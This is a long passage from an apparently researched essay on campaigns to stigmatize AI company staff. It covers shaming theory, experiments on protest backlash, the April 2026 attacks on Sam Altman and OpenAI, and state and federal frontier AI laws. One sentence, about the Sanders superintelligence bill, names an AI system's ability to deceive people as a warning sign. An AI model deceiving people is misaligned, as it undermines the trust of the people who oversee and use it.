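The criminologist John Braithwaite had drawn a similar line between the act and the person in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He argued that shame can reduce crime when it is reintegrative, meaning that people condemn what an offender did, continue to treat the offender as one of them, and eventually forgive. Stigmatizing shaming treats the offender as a bad person and has no clear end. He expected it to increase crime, because people whom respectable society rejects look for approval among others it has rejected. Unlike former offenders, AI staff don't have to seek out such company, because they already work with colleagues who share their position and can reassure them.

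Researchers in Canberra tested part of this theory in the late 1990s. They randomly sent offenders who had admitted what they did either to court or to a conference, where offenders met with their own supporters and the victim, if there was one, to discuss the harm and agree on how to repair it. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and Daniel Woods reported in 2000 that conferences reduced reoffending among young violent offenders by 38 offences per 100 offenders a year compared with court. Conferences made no clear difference for young people who had stolen or damaged property. Drink-drivers who went to conferences committed six more offences per 100 offenders a year than those who went to court.

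The drink-driving result is the most relevant to AI. Most of those drivers had not hurt anyone, so there was often no victim present to describe what they had done. People who build frontier models are in a similar position, because the catastrophe Miller fears has not happened. An advocate can describe future victims, but an engineer can reply that there will not be any.

The trials don't settle whether Braithwaite was right about stigma, because they compared conferences with courts and didn't test the effect of ostracizing offenders. The offenders had also admitted breaking the law, whereas most AI staff don't accept that they have done anything wrong.

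Miller's plan offers AI workers a way back, as Braithwaite recommends, but ostracizes them first. Someone whom advocates have called a traitor must trust those same advocates to welcome them later. Miller can promise personal forgiveness but can't make landlords, relatives or future employers forget. The plan offers forgiveness to whistleblowers, who may lose shares, friends and the chance of another job in the industry, but makes no clear offer to someone who only wants to resign quietly and work on something harmless. If campaigners want people to leave, they could make leaving the condition for forgiveness and whistleblowing optional.

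### Should safety researchers be exempt?

Miller would stigmatize safety researchers at frontier developers along with their colleagues, arguing that safety work there mostly improves the companies' image. Other advocates think these researchers are the last people who should leave.

Joe Rogero tells engineers never to take a job at a frontier developer, even to work on safety. Rogero's main argument is that most safety research at these companies enables or excuses building more powerful models without solving the hard problems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed the method to make models behave better, but it also helped make chatbots marketable. Rogero adds that new employees won't be able to change the direction of a company that is trying to keep up with its competitors.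 Would-be whistleblowers may never see the most sensitive information, and they can usually speak out only once.

80,000 Hours agrees that most jobs at frontier developers mainly speed up the creation of dangerous systems, and it advises against taking those jobs. But it thinks some positions in safety research, security and policy may be among the most useful anywhere, because staff inside have better models, more computing power and more influence over how the company behaves. As an example of one company's safety work spreading, it cites a policy Anthropic published in 2023 that tied the development of stronger models to safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year.

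80,000 Hours and Rogero both accept that safety research can speed up AI development, and both use reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. Rogero thinks no company is on track to make superhuman AI safe, so research that helps them continue does harm even when it achieves its aims. If Rogero is right, stigma that drives safety researchers out does little harm and removes the companies' best excuse, but if 80,000 Hours is right, it removes people who are making a catastrophe less likely.

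They agree that applicants are making a common but weak excuse when they say that a job at a frontier developer does no harm because somebody else would take it. 80,000 Hours answers that a company picks the candidate it expects to do the work best, so the person it hires probably speeds up the work more than the runner-up would have.

A second experiment by Schneider and colleagues suggests that stigma would repel people who could do good from the inside. Workers hired for the immoral job had to send out a false statement about gun violence and move money from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for looser gun laws. They could move less money if they gave up some of their own pay. The researchers fixed the number of jobs, and simulated workers took any that people refused, so refusing prevented no harm. Someone who cared only about results should have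 taken the job and moved the smaller amount. The more scrupulous participants were still less willing than others to take the job, because they didn't want to be involved with the work.

People who did take the immoral job were more considerate than the researchers had expected. They paid to reduce its harm more often than people in a comparable moral job paid to increase its benefit. The researchers speculated that the higher wages made workers feel able to afford this, or that workers wanted to make up for what they were doing. Either way, a company that loses its most scrupulous applicants doesn't necessarily end up with staff who are indifferent to harm.

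Campaigners could exempt safety researchers, but companies decide who has that job title. If only safety staff escaped the stigma, companies would have a reason to put the word "safety" in more job descriptions. Campaigners could instead judge people by their actual work, as 80,000 Hours advises applicants to do. Friends and colleagues who understand the research can do this, but a neighbour or a landlord will know only the name of the company.

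### If AI does the work

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. Miller's argument that stigma would deprive developers of talent dates from 2023, when people did nearly all of this work. A bad reputation among engineers does less harm to a company that can replace a departing engineer with more computing power.

How much less depends on what the remaining people do. Suppose, in the same invented example, that AI does 80% of the company's work and its 100 employees do the rest. If the AI systems carry on as before, losing 22 employees reduces total output by only about 4%. But if the systems' work is useful only when an employee chooses the task and checks the result, output could still fall by as much as 22%. In that case, a few irreplaceable experts might have more bargaining power than a large research staff had before.

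Companies are also trying to automate the choosing and checking, so staff will probably lose some of this power over time. Frontier development would then resemble the second Swiss experiment, in which simulated workers filled every job that people refused. Moral objectors in that experiment avoided doing harmful work themselves, but their refusals didn't reduce the amount that was done.

Automation could make refusal by staff less effective long before a stigma like the one on tobacco could form. Public warnings would also lose some force, because a company with fewer employees has fewer potential witnesses. The 1,300 people who signed the July letter may have more influence over the pace of AI development now than they will after another few years of automation. They are using that influence while still employed, and Miller's plan would ostracize them along with everyone else at AI companies.

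## When does stigma provoke backlash or violence?

Ostracism could make AI staff defiant, as shame did with some smokers and fur owners. It could also make bystanders less sympathetic to the campaigners, lead the industry to retaliate, or encourage someone on the fringe of the movement to turn violent. People call all of these "backlash", but they don't have to occur together. For example, a campaign can attract a dangerous follower even if it offends nobody, and a protest that enrages executives can still win over most people who hear about it.

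Defiance may be slow to appear at frontier developers because their leaders have barely noticed that anyone is accusing them. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that executives at several of these companies were surprised to learn how many people dislike AI, and that they considered AI as inevitable as the internet. When Axios asked the head of a company that makes an AI email assistant about the poor polling, he said, "We don't really see that." Executives who think AI will arrive whatever they do also have little reason to feel guilty about building it.

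A campaigner who isn't getting through may be tempted to try something more extreme. Psychologists have tested how bystanders react to that.

### What bystanders think of extreme protest

In a typical experiment, people read about a protest and then rate how much they support the protesters. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. The movements included animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump and to abortion, and the extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalizing property.

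In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their own politics. They tended to see extreme protest as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the protesters and made them identify less with the movement.

Extreme protest can work on institutions even if it loses public support. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the dilemma as a choice between keeping the public on the activists' side and using the tactics most likely to get the attention of people in power. The anti-fur activists who protested outside magazine editors' homes chose the second option, and the publisher gave in.

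Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found what looks like the opposite result. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, they studied the radical flank effect, which is any increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its most extreme members.

In the first, everyone read about two animal rights groups. One always demonstrated peacefully. The second held marches and teach-ins in some versions, and in others blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the always-peaceful group was 5.01 when the second group was also peaceful and 5.25 when the second group was extreme. Average support for the second group was 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it was extreme, a drop about four times as large as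 the peaceful group's gain.

The second experiment was about climate activists, some of whom threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel companies' employees. In both experiments, the moderates gained roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, which is small. Participants seem to have found the moderates less radical by comparison and therefore easier to identify with.

The moderate climate group gained support when the other group used extreme tactics, but not when it made extreme demands. Support for the moderates was about the same whether the other group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year or phase fossil fuels out of cars and heating over 15 years. If the same holds for AI, a group's demand for a permanent ban wouldn't by itself make a group that wants a pause more popular.

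Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes a contrast easy to see. In real life, people may hear about a radical group and a moderate one months apart and remember only that both opposed AI. Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments compare moderates paired with an extreme group to moderates paired with a peaceful one, and don't show how the moderates would have done alone.

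Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real campaign by surveying 1,415 members of the British public before and after a widely publicized disruptive protest by Just Stop Oil, a group that uses civil disobedience against fossil fuels. Over about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organization (p = 0.004), and identified with it more (p = 0.007). But the researchers couldn't choose who noticed the protest, and people who were already becoming interested in climate change might have paid more attention to both groups.

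### How the results fit together

Most of these findings are compatible because they are about support for different groups. A person can be disgusted by activists who throw stones and think better of those who write to Parliament. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) describes two studies by Dasch and colleagues, which found that radical flanks could increase support for moderate groups while reducing it for radical ones.

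The results for support for the cause are less consistent. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that support fell. Joly found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists, but that it had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes similar findings by Nylund and colleagues, who studied 178 Australian psychology students and a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of activists who held placards, but they didn't turn against the wider climate movement.

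A much larger French experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, did find that extreme protests damaged the cause. Researchers showed a representative sample of 8,001 people a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and compared them with a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These reductions were larger when the protest was more extreme. The extreme protests did not benefit the moderate climate group.

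This result conflicts with the earlier findings about moderates. The French sample was large enough to detect modest losses that Nylund's samples could have missed, so it deserves more weight on the question of harm to the cause. It is unclear why the moderates gained in the United States and Britain but not in France. A moderate group should probably expect at most a small gain from its radicals, and should not count on it.

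None of these experiments is about AI, and none tests Miller's proposal that people shun AI staff and call them evil, which is different from blocking a road. If Feinberg and colleagues are right about the mechanism, bystanders' reactions would depend on whether they think this treatment is immoral. They might object strongly if a landlord refused to renew a young engineer's lease, but not if the target were a rich chief executive.

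Two AI protest groups resemble the moderates and radicals in these experiments. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes lawful protests and lobbies politicians. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, expelled Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. They founded Stop AI in 2024 and took part in protests aimed at OpenAI. PauseAI might have gained from the contrast if the public could tell the two groups apart, but their names are similar, and in April 2026 reporters were asking both about the same suspect.

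### The attacks of April 2026

OpenAI had its first serious alarm in November 2025, when it told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". Before that, he had reportedly suggested that Stop AI abandon nonviolence and had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders. Stop AI says it removed him and Reichstadter from the group in 2025. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote about the case in April.

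In early April 2026, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had just backed a plan for a data center in his district. Gibson said a note under the doormat read "No data centers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the police gave no details of a suspect or a motive.

A few days later, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to the federal complaint. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he was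 carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the document was called "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama admitted in it that he had tried to kill Altman, and told Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. The call for redemption implies that the writer regarded Altman as guilty as well as dangerous.

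Two days after the firebomb, two people in their twenties allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Police caught them, but it was unclear whether they had meant to target Altman (Fortune, 2026).

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm. He also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5.

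On July 8, the court heard that he had a mental health diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of the usual prosecution. His lawyer said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. She told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

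In June, the police were looking for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on his behalf, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, but it was a reason not to base a theory on the common assumption that he had acted alone.

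### Who blamed whom

Critics of the AI safety movement blamed its warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She mentioned the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a documentary in which Elmore holds up a sign with a similar message, but accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence. Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, also singled out the rhetoric of the "pause/stop" camp, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*.

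Altman was more conciliatory. Hours after the attack, he posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Fortune (2026) reported that Roon, a pseudonymous account that many people attribute to an OpenAI researcher, criticized the industry more harshly, writing that AI companies were destroying public trust in AI by attacking one another through lobbyists, publicity and lawsuits.

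PauseAI condemned the attack and denied any responsibility for it. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined the group's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and gave him a warning. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Goldman quotes a message from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could also be read as a call for peaceful action, such as a petition.

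PauseAI also argues that movements like it make violence less likely, because they give frightened people something lawful to do and fellow members who urge restraint. Without such movements, it says, desperate people would act alone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly agrees. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can fuel resentment and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

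The suspect's history gives PauseAI's argument only limited support. According to Stop AI, he joined its online forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that nobody there could hear what he was thinking or try to argue him out of it. If the forum had been more tolerant, its members might have learned more, but he might also have gained an audience.

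### What so few cases can tell us

The document found on Moreno-Gama is strong evidence about how its writer chose and justified a target. Someone with no fear of AI would have been very unlikely to travel from Texas to attack the head of OpenAI. But if Moreno-Gama was in acute psychosis, as his lawyer says, he might have fixed on another threat and another victim had he never heard of AI risk, and the document doesn't show whether he would have.

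It also doesn't show whose warnings mattered. He could have read about extinction in PauseAI's chat, in Yudkowsky's work or in interviews with AI executives, who have described the same danger for years. If warnings were to blame, those executives would share the responsibility.

The other cases are even weaker evidence on whether talk of extinction provokes violence. The note at Gibson's home was about data centers, which people oppose for many reasons, and the people accused of shooting at Altman's house may not have been targeting him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centers. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found some of the most threatening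 language in disputes over where to build data centers. A campaign that never mentioned human extinction could therefore still end in threats.

A rough calculation shows why the number of attacks can't settle whether harsher rhetoric causes violence. About two-thirds of American adults, or more than 150 million people, think AI is developing too fast. If each of them had a 1 in 100 million chance of attacking someone over AI in a given year, there would be about 1.5 attacks a year on average. If harsher rhetoric doubled that chance, the average would rise to three. The rhetoric would then be responsible for half of all attacks, even though nearly everyone who heard it would remain harmless. But someone who counted three attacks in one year couldn't tell whether rhetoric had raised the risk, because three or more attacks would happen in about one year in five without it.

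These probabilities are invented, but the difficulty is real and weakens both sides' arguments. PauseAI can't show that the movement is harmless by pointing out that almost all its supporters are peaceful, because a tiny increase in risk across a huge audience can still get someone killed. Weiss-Blatt's example of one man who shared the movement's fears doesn't show that the movement is to blame, since an audience that size would probably include a few such people anyway.

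Better evidence would come from counting threats against AI staff over several years, sorted by motive, and comparing them with threats against executives in other unpopular industries. Hostility to executives already extended beyond AI. Dawn reports that many commenters on TikTok and similar platforms played down or justified the attacks on AI figures and compared the people accused to Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the 2024 murder of a health insurance executive. It also quotes a manager at a security firm who had seen a "clear uptick" in recent months, but the firm has a commercial interest in reporting one.

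Fortune points out that most people outside the technology centres who can name an AI company name OpenAI, and both the November threat and the April firebomb were aimed at it. The attacks suggest that somebody who wants to punish an industry will often choose the person whose name and address are easiest to find. A campaign might rank companies by how dangerous their work is, but a violent follower is unlikely to choose a target on that basis.

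### Hitting back at the critics

An industry can use violence by its opponents to seek legal protection, as American animal businesses did after the arson attacks of the early 1990s, and it can spend money on elections. The US attorney in San Francisco said that prosecutors would treat the attack on Altman as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the suspect was trying to change public policy or coerce officials. That threat does not extend to peaceful protest, although campaigners may worry about what officials will treat as terrorism next time.

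Customers can protect themselves from stigma more quietly, through contract terms. In 2018 Google said it would not renew a military AI contract that many of its employees had protested, and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes another contract that bars the companies from halting service because of a boycott. Such a clause lets a government keep its supplier even if the supplier becomes ashamed of the work. Miller expected disgust to drive suppliers away from AI developers, but contracts like this could keep some of them from leaving.

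The industry and its supporters can also try to discredit their critics. Their favourite word is "doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. A week after the attack, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, on two extremes in the debate. One side expected AI to let everyone live by the beach and paint watercolors, he said, while the other, "the doomers", had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

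Lehane was making fun of both camps, but his second description is odd, since a person can fear humanity's extinction because they love humanity. He described what sort of people the critics are without answering their argument, which is how stigma usually works.

The word also makes it easy to connect critics with violence. When Fortune published the Associated Press report on Moreno-Gama's arrest, it called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in the headline. A professor who testifies to Congress about extinction can get the same label as a man accused of attempted murder, although they share only a fear of extinction.

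Elmore told Goldman that she was in Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when she began getting questions about the attack, and that people were smearing her group. PauseAI complained that a few commentators were using the attack to make the whole movement look extremist. Stop AI's co-leader Valerie Sizemore said that some members were anxious about the association. The smear took up the time of people who had planned to spend the week lobbying, though none of this shows that it worked.

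"Doomer" probably can't become a stigma among the general public, because it is hard to disgrace people for worrying about human survival when most of their neighbours do too. The label could do more harm inside AI companies and government offices, where a few people control jobs and invitations. Many AI workers already keep quiet in meetings for fear of a blacklist. An official who takes extinction seriously might avoid the label by talking only about fraud and job losses, and colleagues would then not hear how serious the official thinks the danger is.

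### Did opinion move after April?

Nothing in the polls suggests that support for slowing AI collapsed after one man's violence on April 10. Support should have fallen if the violence had discredited the whole movement. In May, Axios reported YouGov polling in which just over half of Americans had a negative view of AI, up from 34% three years earlier. In September, a clear majority still said AI was developing too fast.

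These figures can't rule out a smaller effect. The YouGov comparison covers three years, in which AI improved enormously and many people came to fear for their jobs, so the overall rise could hide a dip in April. People can also dislike AI without supporting those who campaign against it. In the protest experiments, the most consistent harm was to the activists' own reputation, but these polls included no questions about PauseAI or Stop AI. Polling the public about both groups in March and again in May could have measured any damage.

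Evidence about recruitment is thinner. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* summarizes a July *Wall Street Journal* article describing disillusioned young people giving up their careers to join think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups that oppose AI. If that impression is right, the attack didn't frighten all of them away. But a newspaper could feature a few striking recruits even while total membership or donations were falling, and checking whether they fell would require the groups' own records from before and after April.

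More recruits would also mean more strangers for volunteer moderators to assess. Moreno-Gama posted 34 messages over two years, and PauseAI's moderators judged that one of them warranted a warning.

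## Does stigma help or hinder regulation?

Miller expected legislators to restrict AI only after the public had come to find it repugnant. If that is right, advocates who want strict laws should build the stigma first. But stigma may also affect a law's content and how well it works, and public contempt for AI companies won't necessarily lead to rules that make people safer.

Stigma makes an industry harder for politicians to defend, because they have to justify supporting it at all rather than just talk about jobs. The industry's experts also lose credibility, so legislators can more easily ignore their warnings that a safety rule will ruin the business. Opponents can run adverts attacking politicians who take its donations. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association argued in 2004 that tobacco companies had come to seem normal by financing political parties, sponsoring the arts and placing executives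 on hospital boards. It believed this appearance of normality often kept governments from acting, so campaigners had to remove it.

Stigma may also hinder regulation. Companies that expect condemnation may tell regulators less. If one political party leads the condemnation, the other may start defending the industry. Angry voters also reward legislators for doing anything at all, so legislators may pass a symbolic rule, or a strict rule against what voters dislike most rather than what is most dangerous.

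### The tobacco settlement

Tobacco is the most encouraging case for the hope that stigma leads to law. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four states had already settled. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, close the Tobacco Institute and put internal documents online. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies raised the price of a pack by about 45 cents almost at once, which passed much of the bill to smokers but also discouraged smoking. However, the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, so the agreement gave the states a financial interest in people continuing to smoke.

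The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, went further and made distrust of the industry official policy. Article 5.3 requires the treaty's parties to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to refuse partnerships with them. An official who follows this advice treats a cigarette maker differently from a brewer because of its business, which is close to the definition of core stigma. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it.

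It is hard to tell whether stigma caused either of these, because lawsuits and documents could have caused both the stigma and the rules. In 1994 thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files leaked, and Mississippi became the first state to sue the industry. The states got around the companies' usual defence, that smokers had accepted the risk, by suing over hospital bills the states themselves had paid. The lawsuits forced the companies to release more documents, which strengthened the lawsuits, and newspapers covered it all. The treaty has a similar history. In 2000 a committee of experts used the industry's own files to show that companies had secretly worked to undermine the World Health Organization.

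Congress offers a partial test, since it could have responded to public anger without a lawsuit. In June 1998, a bill to raise cigarette prices and regulate nicotine died in the Senate after the companies ran a large advertising campaign against it. Five months later, the same companies signed the settlement. So they could defeat a bill even when deeply disgraced, but they chose not to keep fighting state attorneys general who had their files. Congress didn't give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

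Australia is better evidence that stigma helps regulation. Most people in the Western Australian survey disbelieved the industry by 1988, and the national parliament banned most tobacco advertising in 1992, before the American leaks and without a settlement. Doctors had been pressing for a ban for years, so distrust was not the only cause. Stigma probably helped in both countries by making the industry's political allies easier to defeat, but in the United States the documents seem to have mattered more. Critics of AI might therefore gain more from one set of damaging internal documents than from years of condemning the companies as evil.

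### Nuclear power and the fuels that replaced it

Fear of nuclear power also led to strict regulation, which may have killed people. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators intensified inspections, and two large nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley shut down in the 1980s. The economist Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced most of the lost electricity, that air pollution rose near them, and that babies in the most affected counties may have weighed less at birth.

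Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that this cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from deaths due to air pollution, because coal plants and imports replaced much of the nuclear electricity.

These studies are about closing working reactors. It is less clear that fear stopped utilities from building new ones. American utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand had slowed after the oil shock of 1973 and borrowing had become expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision may have been a response to stricter rules, so their result doesn't rule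 out regulation as a cause. But costs also rose in France, where the government kept building despite protests. Piazza and Perretti's estimate also suggests that stigma had a real but limited effect on cancellations.

An advocate who wants to stop frontier AI might regard this history as a success, since American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for three decades, but it should worry someone who wants AI to be regulated and used. If rules or disgust made a carefully tested frontier model expensive, some customers would switch to a downloadable model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. Researchers could show that coal was deadlier than nuclear power by counting deaths per unit of electricity. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so legislators could push people toward the more dangerous ones without finding out.

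### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report serious incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. The law also protects whistleblowers.

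New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but some of its duties begin a year later. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that neither of the other laws requires such audits, and that fines reach $3 million for repeated violations. That is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold, and much less for the largest developers.

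The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a numerical boundary, as drunk-driving laws do. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. It would not cover a start-up that makes a small program for reading X-rays. The law is therefore much better targeted than public opinion. But none of the three laws requires a company to get permission before training or releasing a model.

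### What moved the legislators

California's law followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required companies to be able to shut their models down and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster, but he wanted rules based on evidence and convened a group of experts. In their 2025 report, the experts argued for transparency, using historical cases that included the tobacco companies' concealment of their own research.

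In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The committee hardly condemns anyone. It observes that a frontier model "could help cure disease or design the next pandemic" and weighs the case for acting early. The Senate had already passed an earlier, narrower version of the bill 37 to 0. The committee wanted annual audits starting in 2030, but the final law left them out.

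Particular incidents were more prominent in Illinois. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said there had already been an AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack using AI on a town's water system (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He also alluded to Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release because it was so good at hacking. But he compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning. Governor JB Pritzker was harsher, saying many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation.

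LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan". Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Officials who followed a version of Article 5.3 for AI would have limited their contact with both. That would have spared them some lobbying, but made it harder to use Anthropic's support to answer the claim that the law was unworkable for the industry.

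Speeches are imperfect evidence of motives, because legislators choose reasons that sound good. Public worry may have made it safe to vote yes even where nobody mentioned it. Still, California and Illinois passed their disclosure laws with the help of experts, advocacy groups and alarming incidents, and with little moral condemnation of AI companies, so such laws evidently don't require stigma. A law that stopped companies from building their main product might require it, because it would meet far more resistance.

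### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has used much more moral language. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, blamed "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs". Targeting data centers fits local anger about them, but a moratorium, like the local votes, would not single out frontier AI.

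In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

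The bill's definition shows how hard it is to write condemnation into law. It covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that leading models already qualify, and Reason magazine has attacked the bill, saying it criminalizes today's AI. The bill also bans systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would apply the bill as written.

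The bill's rhetoric attacks the owners of AI companies but not their employees. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several of these employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Miller's plan would have ostracized both. The employees' support is useful to Sanders because they know the technology and seem to have a financial reason to oppose him.

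Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but many prefer milder rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Some supporters may hope that the bill will make audits look moderate by comparison, but extreme demands had no such effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiment.

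So far, the argument has not divided neatly by party. Both sponsors are progressives, and President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But Sanders spoke at a September conference on AI that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also attended, and most voters in both parties think AI is moving too fast. Advocates benefit from this agreement, but language about oligarchs may put it at risk by making a yes vote look like support for Sanders.

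### Attempts to override the states

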